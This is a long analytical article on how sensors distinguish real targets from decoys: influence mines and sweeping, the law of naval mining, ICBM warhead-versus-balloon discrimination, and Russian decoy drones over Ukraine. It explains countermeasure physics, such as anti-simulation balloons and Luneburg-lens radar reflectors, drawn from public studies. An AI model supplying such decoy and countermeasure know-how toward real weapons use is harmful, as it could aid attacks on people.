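The pressure signal is much harder to fake than magnetism or sound. A ship lowers the water pressure beneath it as it passes over a mine, which takes 30 seconds for a 150-meter ship moving at 5 meters per second. A small boat displaces too little water and passes too quickly, and an explosion causes only a brief spike. A towed object would have to displace roughly as much water as a ship to lower the pressure as much and for as long.

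According to Naval Gazing, the best way anyone had found to sweep pressure mines was to send in a real ship. Navies filled old ships with buoyant material to keep them afloat after an explosion. The crews of these "mine bumpers" sat on mattresses or steered by remote control. In 1973, the US Navy used the landing ship USS Washtenaw County as a mine bumper in the harbor at Haiphong, the North Vietnamese port it had closed with its own mines the year before. Helicopters towed sweeps through the approaches.

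Waves change the pressure on a shallow seabed and can cause false alarms that a minesweeper cannot. According to the National Research Council, tidal currents and turbulence can set off pressure mines too. A designer can make the mine respond only to pressure drops that last as long as a ship takes to pass, which excludes most short waves but not a long swell. The slowest ship in the table causes a drop equal to 2 centimeters of water, which even small waves can exceed, so the designer cannot keep lowering the threshold to detect slow ships. Deep water weakens both the waves' effect and the ship's signal, so pressure mines work only within a certain range of depths.

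Researchers have looked for a sweep that does not need a ship. *Minesweeping for pressure actuated mines by air injection into a water column* (2012), a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, tested a device called the Bubble Squid, which releases air underwater. The bubbles lower the pressure on the seabed by making the water above it lighter. In an idealized 20-meter column, replacing a little over 1% of the water with air would lower the pressure by as much as the faster ship in the table does.

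The thesis calls the device a viable concept, based on tow-tank experiments that ended in 2010 with a version three meters across. In a minefield, the device would also have to handle currents and waves, and reduce the water pressure over a ship-sized area while moving at a useful speed. At the time, the US Navy still had no adequate way to sweep pressure mines remotely. If such a device works at sea, the pressure signal will be much easier to fake, though ships will still find it just as hard to hide.

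### Combined triggers and ship counters

Most advanced mines combine sensors, most commonly magnetic and acoustic ones. One reason is to save power. An acoustic sensor precise enough to recognize a ship would drain the battery if it ran all the time, so a simple magnetic sensor stays on and activates it when something magnetic approaches. To set off the mine, a minesweeper has to produce both signals in the right order. Helicopters can tow sweeping equipment that produces both.

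As in the launcher example, a real target can escape by hiding only one of the two signals. A noisy ship with a nonmagnetic hull may pass safely if the magnetic sensor has to activate the acoustic one. The hull gives no protection against a mine that relies on sound alone, as The Maritime Executive's *Two Types of Iranian Mines Detected in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) notes of Iran's Maham 3, which it describes as an acoustic mine.

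Accounts of the Maham 3 differ. CBS News' *U.S. intel assessment says military identified at least 10 mines* reports that it has both magnetic and acoustic sensors. Sutton (2026) may explain the difference in *Guide To Iran's Naval Mines*, which describes a basic acoustic version to which Iran can add a magnetic trigger, mainly for use against submarines. The captain of a nonmagnetic ship would need to know which version was in the water, and whether the magnetic trigger could fire the mine by itself or only when the acoustic trigger also detected the ship.

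A mine that requires both a pressure change and a magnetic signal avoids many of the false alarms that a pressure sensor would cause alone, because a wave can lower the pressure on the seabed but does not have a ship's magnetic field.

A ship counter keeps a mine from firing until a set number of ships, or convincing imitations, have passed. This makes sweeping harder but doesn't improve the mine's ability to recognize ships. Naval Gazing gives 15 as the traditional maximum, so a minesweeper has to cover the same water 16 times to be sure it is clear. A clock can also keep the mine inactive at first, and passes during that time do not count. According to Sutton, Iran's Maham 2 seabed mine has both a counter and a delay of up to several days.

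Ship counters make it hard for a minesweeper to know whether an area is clear. If nothing explodes after ten passes, there may be no mines, or the mines may be set to skip ten or more ships. Counters also limit the minelayer, because if nobody sweeps, a mine set to skip 15 ships lets 15 real ones through and then explodes under the sixteenth, whatever ship that is.

### Looking for the mine instead

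As mines became harder to trigger with false signals, navies turned from sweeping to minehunting, finding each mine with sonar and destroying it. The National Research Council said in 2001 that pressure mines, which magnetic and acoustic sweeps do not affect, had to be hunted. In PBS's *U.S. says it's clearing Iranian mines*, former minesweeper officer Steven Wills compares minehunting to pulling individual weeds and minesweeping to mowing the grass.

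In minehunting, the navy uses sonar to recognize mines, while the minelayer tries to hide them and plants dummies. Mines can sink into mud, and in 2001 trained dolphins were the only reliable way to detect them there. Dummies are cheap, and Naval Gazing says a competent minelayer puts down dozens for each real mine. Rocks and discarded refrigerators can have a similar effect. A navy can map harmless objects in peacetime and later check only new ones, but the National Research Council found that such mapping was short of money. It also noted that where there are too many objects to hunt, the navy may have to go back to sweeping.

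A recent example comes from the Strait of Hormuz, in the war that began when Israel and the United States attacked Iran in February 2026. *How Iran Can Stop Shipping With Mines* (Perry, 2026) estimates that Iran had between 5,000 and 6,000 mines before the war. It seems to have laid very few in the strait. CBS News reported in March that US intelligence had found at least a dozen. By late August, US forces had cleared more than 200 mine-like objects from the main shipping lane, and US officials told Axios (*That sucker is open*, 2026) that only 11 of them, about one in 18, were real mines. The two counts agree, but both come from US officials and neither has independent confirmation.

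A minelayer can also fake a whole minefield. Naval Gazing notes that a press release is enough, as is a submarine that leaves port with minelaying equipment and returns with it empty. An opponent who believes the minefield is real has to stay away or spend weeks searching for mines. US officials said in July 2025 that Iran had loaded mines onto vessels the previous month without laying them, and they did not rule out a ruse.

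In late 2026 Iran repeatedly said that tankers had hit mines. Its Revolutionary Guards claimed five in one day, according to Reuters' *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine* (2026). These claims are doubtful. On November 21 Iran's navy reported a mine strike, while a British maritime agency reported that unidentified projectiles had hit tankers in the same area. Reuters could not establish whether the navy and the agency were describing the same events (*Two Tanker Incidents Reported Near Oman; Vessel Hit Mine East Of Hormuz*, 2026).

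Shafaq News' *IRGC* cites US officials who told the New York Times that Iranian drones and missiles had hit at least 15 commercial ships in the second half of November. It also reports the US military's statement that the main lanes were free of mines. The naval experts in Stickings and Watkins (2026), *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*, were also skeptical of Iran's announcements about mines. Both governments had reasons to slant their accounts, since Iran wanted ships to avoid routes it had not approved and the United States wanted them to use the lanes it protected. The Iranian announcements are therefore weak evidence of how well influence mines recognize ships.

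### A large ship is not necessarily a warship

A mine may correctly detect a large ship and still destroy one that its owner had no right to attack. Water pressure is an especially poor way to tell warships from merchant ships. A fully loaded supertanker displaces around 300,000 tons of water and a destroyer about 9,000, so raising the threshold to exclude small boats still leaves the tanker as the easiest target. Tuning a mine to a particular engine, such as the LM2500 gas turbine, narrows the range of targets, but several navies use the LM2500, and the ocean liner Queen Mary 2 has two turbines of a closely related model.

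The Hague Convention VIII of 1907, the main treaty on sea mines, bans drifting mines that stay dangerous for more than an hour after their users lose control of them, and moored mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose. It also bans laying mines off an enemy's coasts and ports solely to intercept commercial shipping. Users of moored mines must take "every possible precaution" to protect peaceful shipping. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit.

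These rules place responsibility on the people who choose a mine's location and issue the warnings. None of them requires the mine itself to distinguish a warship from a merchant ship. Whatever its sensors measure, a mine will mostly meet warships in a closed naval harbor and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. A warning helps only if ships have another route and believe that route is safe.

The convention names only contact mines, because influence mines did not yet exist, and it applies only when every belligerent has joined it. The words "sole object" also let a minelayer claim that the target was a warship, which is easy when warships escort tankers. The International Court of Justice nevertheless relied on the principles behind the convention in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. It held, in wording not limited to contact mines, that a state violates those principles if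 it mines waters that other states' ships have a right to use and gives no warning at all.

Better sensors would not fully solve the problem, because a ship's legal status depends on facts that magnetism, sound and water pressure do not reveal. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 statement of the law of naval warfare by a group of experts, allows attacks on merchant ships in some circumstances, such as when they sail in a convoy escorted by enemy warships. A tanker can become a lawful target when it joins such a convoy and stop being one when it leaves, even though its hull and engine have not changed.

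## Missile defense: telling warheads from decoys in space

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) carries a nuclear warhead more than 5,500 kilometers, mostly through space. Its engines burn for a few minutes, and then the warhead coasts until it falls back into the atmosphere above its target. The United States has one system designed to destroy ICBM warheads by hitting them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), and it tries to do so while they coast. By then a spent rocket stage, pieces of insulation and perhaps some decoys are traveling along nearly the same path. Engineers call the task of finding the warhead among these objects midcourse discrimination.

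A warhead's mass is a conserved feature, because nobody can make a nuclear weapon as light as a balloon decoy. Decoys as heavy as warheads would take up payload that the attacker could use for more warheads. But sensors thousands of kilometers away can't measure mass directly. They can only measure its effects, such as how quickly air slows an object, and few of these effects occur in space.

### Three phases of flight

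*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society study first published in 2022 and since revised, considers ICBMs fired from North Korea at the United States. The durations it gives for the three phases of flight show that a longer phase does not always offer more useful signals.

| Phase | Duration | Main signals | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost: the engines burn | 3 to 5 minutes | Bright exhaust | Interceptors have to be close and leave almost at once |
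| Midcourse: everything coasts in space | 20 to 30 minutes | Radar echo, infrared glow, spin and wobble | Light decoys follow the warhead's path |
| Terminal: objects re-enter the air at about 100 km | Under a minute | How sharply air slows each object | Only interceptors near the target can reach the warhead |

### Exhaust is hard to hide but soon gone

A missile's exhaust is the hardest signal in the table for an attacker to change. The missile must burn fuel to climb, and faking the exhaust of an ICBM takes another large rocket. Satellites and radars detect the launch within about a minute.

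The attacker can change how long the boost phase lasts. North Korea's Hwasong-15 burns liquid fuel, while its newer Hwasong-18 burns solid fuel and finishes much sooner. To protect the whole continental United States, an interceptor would have to reach a Hwasong-15 within about 260 seconds of launch, but a Hwasong-18 within about 145. Sensors need the first 65 seconds of a Hwasong-15's flight, or the first 45 of a Hwasong-18's, to work out where to aim. That leaves an interceptor 195 seconds to reach the older missile and only 100 to reach the newer one. At 5 kilometers per second, it covers at most 500 kilometers in 100 seconds, and a safe base is typically at least that far away.

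These figures assume that the interceptor launches as soon as it can be aimed. If commanders took 30 seconds to decide, a 5-kilometer-per-second interceptor would have to start about 120 kilometers closer to catch a Hwasong-15. The American Physical Society says commanders would use that time to check, among other things, whether the report is of a real ICBM, another type of missile or a fake. People therefore have the least time to check the signal that is hardest to fake.

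A rocket's exhaust reveals that it is large but not what it carries. In 2020, for example, Iran launched a satellite on a rocket that it could probably turn into a long-range missile. An error could be serious, because interceptors aimed at missiles from many parts of North Korea would fly over China, and those that missed would come down there or in Russia. The interceptor also has to hit the rocket's body, not the glowing plume behind it, and nobody has yet demonstrated the switch from tracking the plume to tracking the body.

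Interceptors in orbit would avoid the problem of bases, but each one passes over North Korea only briefly. Keeping one within reach of a single Hwasong-15 at all times would take at least 400 interceptors, and a Hwasong-18 would require at least 1,600. The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) had already advised the Pentagon to stop spending on boost-phase defense, partly because of the cost of such a fleet.

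### Why a balloon keeps up with a warhead

In space, the only significant force on a coasting object is gravity. The Earth, with mass M, pulls on an object of mass m at distance r with a force of GMm/r², where G is a constant. Dividing the force by the object's mass gives its acceleration:

a = GM / r²

An object's mass cancels out of the equation for its motion under gravity, so a balloon weighing a kilogram and a warhead weighing several hundred follow the same path if they leave the missile at the same speed and in the same direction. If one gets a push of 1 meter per second as it leaves, the two will be roughly 1.5 kilometers apart after 25 minutes, regardless of which is heavier.

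Radar and infrared sensors do not measure mass directly either. Metal reflects radar waves at its surface, so a thin metal coating can return much the same echo as a solid object of the same shape. The infrared power P that an object gives off is

P = εσAT⁴

where A is its surface area, T its temperature, ε a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the surface material, and σ a constant. All of these are properties of the surface. The American Physical Society concludes that balloons of aluminum-coated plastic film can effectively mimic a warhead to radar, infrared sensors and cameras, and that a missile could release many of them.

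### Disguising the warhead as a decoy

An attacker can also make the warhead look like a decoy, which engineers call anti-simulation. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a history by the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes this from imitation, in which the decoy copies the warhead. In the simplest case, the warhead travels inside a balloon among similar empty ones. This combines hiding and faking, since the balloon conceals the warhead's own appearance and makes it look like a decoy.

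Anti-simulation can be easier than building decoys that imitate a warhead, because the attacker can disguise the warhead with a simple appearance that is easy to reproduce. An imitation has to match a complicated object in every signal the defense measures, and its builder may not know which signals those are. The balloons used in anti-simulation can also all differ in size and temperature, so that the one holding the warhead does not stand out.

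The disguise also makes the defense's prior knowledge less useful. The interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that steers itself into the target. The kill vehicle's computer compares its infrared readings with stored information about how the warhead should look, but a warhead inside a balloon may match none of that information. The balloon can also be so large that the kill vehicle tears through it without hitting the warhead squarely enough to disable it.

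A balloon that encloses the warhead may also be easier to test than decoys that look like it. The American Physical Society thinks lookalike decoys might need flight tests, which other countries can observe, whereas an attacker might be able to test an enclosing balloon adequately in a laboratory, out of sight. The defense would then have no examples to learn from until after an attack.

Attackers gain a great deal if the defense cannot tell decoy balloons from the warhead. The current US system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), has 44 interceptors that cost about $70 million each, and the plan is to fire four or five at every object that might be the warhead. At four per object, one warhead and ten convincing balloons would use up all 44. Firing at a balloon in midcourse harms nobody on the ground but uses about $280 million worth of interceptors, while mistaking the warhead for a balloon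 could let it destroy a city.

Firing several interceptors at each object only helps if their failures are independent. GMD hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and the time of the study. If each shot had an independent 55% chance of hitting, four shots at the warhead would succeed about 96% of the time, but if the system mistakes an empty balloon for the warhead and fires all four at it, none will hit the warhead.

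### What air reveals, and how late

Once the objects fall back into the air, mass matters. Air resistance slows an object at a rate of

a = ρv² / (2β)

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the object's speed, and β is its mass divided by its drag area, which is its cross-section adjusted for how streamlined it is. As an illustration, take a balloon with a β of 0.3 kilograms per square meter and a warhead with a β of 10,000, both moving at 7 kilometers per second. The table uses air densities from the US Standard Atmosphere of 1976, a published reference table, and gives deceleration in g, where 1 g is 9.8 meters per second lost every second.

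| Altitude | Air density (kg/m³) | Balloon slows at | Warhead slows at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.2 g | 0.000006 g |
| 109 km | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 g | 0.00003 g |
| 100 km | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 g | 0.00014 g |
| 40 km | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | (already far behind) | 1 g |

At any given altitude and speed, air slows this balloon about 33,000 times as strongly as the warhead, so the two objects separate within seconds after 25 minutes in which a radar could not tell them apart. The National Research Council gives similar altitudes. It says light decoys slow noticeably between 70 and 100 kilometers, and warheads below about 40. The invented balloon is very light, so it falls behind the warhead a little earlier than those decoys would.

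By then, little time is left. A warhead falling at 23 degrees to the horizontal, a plausible angle for an ICBM, covers the last 109 kilometers of altitude in about 40 seconds. If the defense waits 10 seconds for the balloon to fall behind the warhead, an interceptor that then flies for 20 seconds at 3 kilometers per second can reach at most 60 kilometers. A defense that relies on air to expose decoys can therefore protect a city or a military base, but not a country.

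The American Physical Society says in one place that air strips away light decoys only in the final 10 seconds or so of flight, but elsewhere puts the limit at the last minute. For a balloon this light, the calculation above fits the last minute better, because the gap opens well before the final 10 seconds. Heavier decoys would keep up for longer.

A decoy must be heavy to stay convincing deep in the atmosphere, and the added weight removes its price advantage over a warhead. According to CSIS, US planners found in the 1960s that adding another warhead cost about as much as adding such a decoy and was more likely to get a weapon through. Support within the Air Force shifted from decoys to multiple warheads. An attacker who can't cheaply fake warheads in the atmosphere may therefore add real ones. Patriot intercepts missiles at altitudes where light decoys do not work, so its successes against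 missiles in Ukraine are weak evidence about ICBM defense.

### The case for watching longer

The National Research Council thought the best way to tell warheads from decoys in midcourse, as they travel through space, was to have an X-band radar, which uses short radio waves, and the infrared sensor on the approaching interceptor observe the objects together for more than 100 seconds. It criticized the existing system for not using this approach.

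Part of the argument concerns resolution. The smallest distance that a radar can separate along its line of sight is

ΔR = c / (2B)

where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies in the radar's pulse. The older warning radars that GMD uses for tracking have a B of only a few million hertz. At 5 million hertz, ΔR is 30 meters, so a warhead and a balloon 20 meters farther away may merge into one echo. At 1 billion hertz, which X-band radars can manage, it is 15 centimeters. That is fine enough to measure the length of a warhead about a meter long.

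Some effects of mass appear only gradually, so sensors need time to detect them. An object with little mass heats and cools quickly, so its infrared glow may change faster than a warhead's as it passes between sunlight and shadow. Spin and wobble depend on how an object's mass is distributed, and the jolt of leaving the missile may make a balloon and a warhead wobble differently. Radars close enough to watch the missile release its load could help rule out objects too light to be a threat, presumably because releasing something heavy changes the missile's motion more.

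All of these signals are stand-ins for mass, and an attacker can alter each of them. The American Physical Society notes that attackers could vary the objects' temperature and motion. Still, a decoy that must imitate a warhead for several minutes to two kinds of sensor is harder to build than one that must do so only for a moment. But the sensors are not fully independent, because a nuclear explosion in space could disturb radar tracking and create an infrared background too bright for the kill vehicle. X-band radars would be affected less than the warning radars.

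The National Research Council expected "an adequate level of discrimination performance" and a reasonable chance of staying generally ahead of countries such as North Korea and Iran. But it wrote that there is "no static answer" to whether defenses can cope with decoys, because this depends on what each side spends and knows about the other. The detailed analysis is in a classified appendix, so outsiders cannot check it. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2012), a US advocacy group, replied that the government should not expand the system until it could show that it worked against decoys.

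The Missile Defense Agency, which develops these systems, chose a large new radar in Alaska instead of building what the council had proposed. The radar uses longer waves than X-band, so it measures objects less finely. Current kill vehicles first detect the objects as points of light about one minute before impact, well short of 100 seconds, and can make out shapes only in the last few seconds. The idea of long combined observation therefore remains largely untested.

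### How hard it is to build a decoy that works

History gives some support to those who doubt that effective decoys are easy to make. The United States had spent $1.9 billion by 1978 on its main program for getting warheads past defenses, or about $9.4 billion in 2024 dollars, according to CSIS. An early set of decoys and other devices for the Navy's Polaris missile could not have defeated the Soviet defense it was meant for. Because the designers misjudged what the Soviet radars measured, the decoys were too small for those low-frequency radars to detect, and the jammers worked on the wrong frequencies.

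The Soviet Union tested inflatable decoys against its own experimental missile defense in 1961. Grigory Kisunko, who designed the defense, recalled that its operators could tell the decoys from the missile and that they intercepted it. The institute that made the decoys recorded that, two years later, a state commission thought highly of its work. Both had a motive to present their own work favorably, but the accounts do at least show that inflatable decoys in space do not always fool radar operators.

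Decoy builders also have to adapt when the defense changes. They may need years to design and check a decoy, while the defense can update its software secretly, and the decoy's owner might not find out until a war. CSIS concludes that realistic testing is the main expense. By 1991 a single flight test could cost $100 million, and US planners never trusted decoys enough to reduce the number of warheads.

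Those planners wanted near certainty against a large Soviet defense. A country that only wants a fair chance of getting one warhead through can accept a decoy that might fail. Anti-simulation also weakens the argument from testing, if ground tests are enough. North Korea's actual ability is unclear. In June 2024 it claimed to have tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but South Korean video suggests the test probably failed. In 1999, US intelligence predicted that countries like North Korea would probably have such devices by the time they first flew long-range missiles.

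### What GMD has faced in tests

Tests of GMD have included decoys, but these were easy to tell from the mock warhead. According to the American Physical Society, they were deliberately much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use that difference. Every successful test was timed so that the sun lit the target against a dark background. As of 2021, no flight test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures. Like ordinary test scores for any recognizer, these results mainly measure performance when the opponent isn't trying hard to defeat the system.

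The Pentagon's independent test office, known as DOT&E, is more positive. In its fiscal 2025 assessment, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the office reports that GMD has demonstrated it can defend the country against a small number of missiles "employing simple countermeasures", provided all the supporting sensors are available. This finding carries some weight because the office does not run the program and has criticized it for years. But the public assessment does not define "simple", and its wording on this point is nearly the same as the previous year's.

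The same assessment cautions that flight tests, ground tests and computer models have covered only a limited variety of realistic countermeasures and attack sizes. DOT&E has pointed out since fiscal 2021 that opponents develop new threats faster than the Missile Defense Agency develops targets and models to represent them. The agency also stopped funding a full simulation of the system, and DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without one. In June 2025 the new Alaska radar tracked a realistic ICBM target, but GMD only simulated the interception.

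GMD might therefore stop one or two missiles whose decoys resemble those in the tests. No public evidence shows that it could find a warhead hidden in one of several similar balloons. The Pentagon and the physicists disagree less than it may appear, because the Pentagon is describing the system's past results in easy cases, while the physicists are asking how it would perform in hard ones.

### Golden Dome

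In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defense, now called Golden Dome, against every kind of missile attack. Its first stage, due by 2028, is meant to deter only a strike on US leaders or a limited attack by a country such as North Korea, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. It would mostly use equipment the Pentagon already owns. A second stage, set for 2035, would add new sensors and weapons. The program's head, General Michael Guetlein, estimates the cost at $185 billion through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully meets Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

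The plans include interceptors in orbit, despite the 2012 advice against them. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that the Space Force has made 20 agreements with 12 companies to develop them and wants to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028. An interceptor that hits a missile while its engines burn doesn't have to deal with decoys, because the missile hasn't released them yet. The program is also meant to work in midcourse, where it would have to deal with decoy balloons like any other system.

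In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, published by War on the Rocks, Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego expect that over the next 15 years, even with the planned improvements, GMD will not reliably handle more than a few missiles carrying simple countermeasures. They led the American Physical Society's study, so their article restates its judgment and does not independently confirm it. Grego was also affiliated with the Union of Concerned Scientists.

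New satellites might let sensors watch the objects for longer. DOT&E lists a Discriminating Space Sensor, still in development, that is supposed to track objects and tell them apart in every phase of flight. An earlier satellite project ended in 2013, after the National Research Council found that it would orbit too far from the objects to help much with telling them apart. The new sensor will have to avoid that weakness and then be shown to work against disguised warheads, which GMD's tests have not included.

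Major General Mark Piper of the US-Canadian air defense command wants an automated network that responds within milliseconds instead of waiting for human decisions, according to La Nación. That could save seconds in the boost phase, but it would leave nobody time to question a mistaken report. In midcourse, people have time to decide whether to fire, but the kill vehicle's computer makes the final choice of which object to hit. Having a person confirm that choice would help little, because a person with the same radar and infrared data could not tell any better which balloon was empty.

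## Attack drones over Ukraine: cheap radar decoys

Since 2024 Russia has sent unarmed decoy drones into Ukraine among its armed ones, much as a missile might release balloons around its warhead. Faking a target is harder in the air than in space because the decoy needs wings, an engine and fuel to keep up with the drone it imitates. Defenders also have longer to look, because a drone flying at 180 kilometers per hour takes almost three hours to cover 500 kilometers, while a warhead coasts through space for less than half an hour.

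The armed drone is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran-2. It is about 3.5 meters long, has a 50-horsepower piston engine and explodes when it reaches its target. Its warhead weighed a little over 50 kilograms at first and about 90 in a later version, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*.

Russia's two main decoys are the Gerbera and the Parodiya ("parody"). The Gerbera is shaped like the Geran but is smaller. It contains plywood and foam, according to Perepechko's *Russian fake drones “Gerbers” have foreign parts*. The Parodiya is smaller still, at roughly 2 by 2 meters, according to a prosecutor's office that Gwara Media quotes.

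Associated Press' *Operation False Target* traces the decoy plan to late 2022. A person familiar with Russian drone production told the agency that Russia wanted Ukrainian crews never to know whether they faced an armed drone or a foam decoy. The same person said that in late 2024 one factory was building about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day. That single anonymous account puts decoys at about 80% of the factory's output, while Ukraine's figures put them at about half of launches at the time. A second Russian plant also builds armed drones, which may explain part of the gap.

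### How a small lens imitates a large drone

A radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes. Engineers express the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, σ, in square meters. For a large metal ball, σ equals the area of its outline, so an object with a σ of 1 square meter returns the same echo as a metal ball a little over a meter across, whatever the object's real size.

Foam and plywood return little of a radar pulse, so Russian builders add a Luneburg lens. This is a ball whose material slows radio waves most at its center and hardly at all near its surface, which bends the waves as they pass through. If a is the ball's radius, the material at distance r from the center has a refractive index, the measure of how much it slows the waves, of

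n(r) = √(2 − (r/a)²)

Waves arriving from one direction meet at a single point on the far side of the ball. A metal coating there reflects them, and the lens turns them back into a parallel beam toward the radar as they leave. The lens doesn't have to be aimed, because it works for any radar on the opposite side of the ball from the coating.

The size of the echo follows from two steps. The lens collects waves over a disk of area A = πa². A metal ball would scatter what it collects in all directions, but the lens concentrates it into a beam, which at wavelength λ is stronger by a factor of 4πA/λ². Multiplying the two gives the peak radar cross-section:

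σ = A · 4πA/λ² = 4π³a⁴/λ²

For a lens with a radius of 10 centimeters and a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimeters, this is 124 × 0.0001 / 0.0009, or about 14 square meters. Radar cross-section is therefore a very poor guide to an object's size, since a metal ball would have to be more than 4 meters across to return as much as this 20-centimeter-wide lens.

A real lens returns somewhat less than this ideal figure, but still far more than a decoy needs. Halving the radius cuts σ to one sixteenth, or about 0.9 square meters, so a builder can easily match a Geran's echo by choosing the right lens. The match holds only for some radars, because the original 10-centimeter lens has a σ of only 1.2 square meters at a wavelength of 10 centimeters. A defender with radars on two wavelengths could in principle identify a decoy by checking whether its echo changes between them as a Geran's would.

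Making a real drone's echo weaker takes much more work. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so halving the range at which a radar detects a drone requires cutting the drone's radar cross-section to one sixteenth. Russia more often hides its drones by flying them low. A Ukrainian commander with the call sign Varshava says in Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) that some now fly at 100 meters, where trees and hills can hide a drone from radar until it is almost overhead.

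The American Miniature Air-Launched Decoy (MALD), which has its own turbojet, imitates an aircraft more completely than a Luneburg lens does. Its actual design is secret, but BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* describes the likely method based on a Boeing patent. The decoy receives a radar's pulse and alters it before sending it back. It splits and delays the pulse to suggest a longer aircraft, adds the flicker that a jet engine's blades would cause, and varies the signal's strength as a large aircraft's skin would. A Luneburg lens makes none of these changes, but it doesn't need to against a radar that shows each drone as a single point.

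### What else the defenders can measure

In November 2024 Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, told the Associated Press that a drone was "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude. Crews could not identify it in flight, so they had to jam it or shoot at it. By May 2025 he said that experienced people could recognize decoys by their sound, appearance and way of flying, according to NV's *Ukrainian troops identify Shahed and fake drones by sound* (2025). He gave no error rates, and a military spokesman has reason to sound reassuring. But his account is plausible, because each of these signals costs more to copy than a radar echo.

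**Speed and height.** A decoy needs powered flight to have a convincing track. Russia hung radar reflectors on balloons in early 2023, apparently without success, according to *Ukraine Decoy UAV*, and their drift with the wind would have distinguished them from drones. A small piston engine makes the track mostly convincing. Estimates put the top speed of the Gerbera decoy at about 160 kilometers per hour and that of the armed Geran-2 at 185 to 250, but Russia can close this gap at no extra cost by flying the armed drones more slowly. It can also fly both at similar heights. Range is harder to match. Estimates for the Gerbera run from 300 to 600 kilometers, so a drone still flying much farther than that from its launch site is more likely to be armed.

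A foam decoy with a small piston engine cannot keep up with a jet-powered drone. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026), the jet-powered Geran-3 reaches 370 kilometers per hour and the Geran-4 about 500. Varshava says his unit can immediately tell from radar that a jet is coming. A jet can slow down to hide among the slower drones, and has to slow down on long routes anyway to save fuel, but interceptor drones can then catch it. High speed is a conserved feature for as long as Russia wants the protection it gives.

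**Sound.** Ukraine installed cheap acoustic sensors mainly to find drones, because many flew too low for its radars. According to RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*, these sensors, mobile spotting teams and a shared digital map together solved the tracking problem. Petrov notes in *Ukraine conflict* that a network of acoustic sensors suits loud, slow drones. The sensors also send out no signals that could reveal their location.

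Telling a decoy from a Geran by ear takes more skill than detecting either. After Parodiya drones flew toward Kyiv in May 2026, many residents reported hearing drones approach, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses Parodiya decoy drones again during attack on Kyiv Oblast* (2026). The difference trained listeners hear probably comes from the engine. A Geran needs a large engine to lift its warhead, while a decoy uses a small one to save money. A loudspeaker could perhaps supply the missing noise for much less than a large engine would cost, so sound may become a less reliable signal. Sound also arrives late, taking about nine seconds to travel 3 kilometers, during which a drone flying at 180 kilometers per hour covers roughly 450 meters.

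**Camera images.** At close range, an interceptor drone's camera can show that a decoy is smaller and more simply built than a Geran. A foam decoy could copy the Geran's full size without explosives, though this would add some cost and drag. The camera can't show whether there is a warhead inside. A Ukrainian soldier who shoots down drones told the Associated Press that crews learn what a drone contains only after it is down, and that one he saw held rags and foam. Equipment on the outside can also be fake. CSIS reports that within four months of the first Geran with an air-to-air missile, others were carrying dummy missiles.

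**Radio.** Some drones carry modems that let Russian operators steer them and that relay signals between drones. In March 2026 Varshava called the share of steerable drones quite low, but two months later the head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's ground forces put it at about 30%. CSIS writes that every series of Geran was part of the network by early 2026. Gerberas also carry these modems, so a transmission does not distinguish armed drones from decoys. Nor does silence show that a drone is a decoy, because an armed drone on a preset route does not need to transmit.

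### How many decoys, and at what price

Ukrainian military intelligence said that about half of the more than 2,000 drones Russia launched in October 2024 were decoys, according to UNN's *Russia is unable to produce even “Parodya” drones on its own* (2024). In March 2025, Ihnat put the share at a little under half, according to Apostrophe's *The Air Force revealed interesting details about simulator drones* (2025). Since September 2025, Ukrainian officials have published approximate numbers of armed drones for each attack. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) adds these up by month, and *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2026) continues the series.

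| Period | Decoys as a share of launches | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | About 50% | Military intelligence, in UNN |
| March 2025 | A little under 50% | Air Force, in Apostrophe |
| October 2025 | 42% | Official counts, in Anokhin |
| November 2025 | 38% | Official counts, in Anokhin |
| December 2025 | 40% | Official counts, in Anokhin |
| April 2026 | 34% | Official counts, in Institute for Science and International Security |

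The share of decoys varies from night to night. Anokhin finds that it usually rises in mass attacks and can fall to 20% in small, targeted ones, so an attack's size is a clue to what share of its drones are armed. Ukrainian intelligence expected Russia to build 60,000 armed long-range drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, which would make decoys 45% of production. Jet-powered drones may be changing those plans. For the week of November 22 to 28, 2026, UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* cites military figures of 1,126 jets among more than 1,900 drones. Decoys and piston-engined Gerans made up the other 40%.

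Decoys also make air defense look better than it is. In December 2025, 886 of 5,131 drones (17%) hit something. If all 886 were armed, 29% of the armed drones got through.

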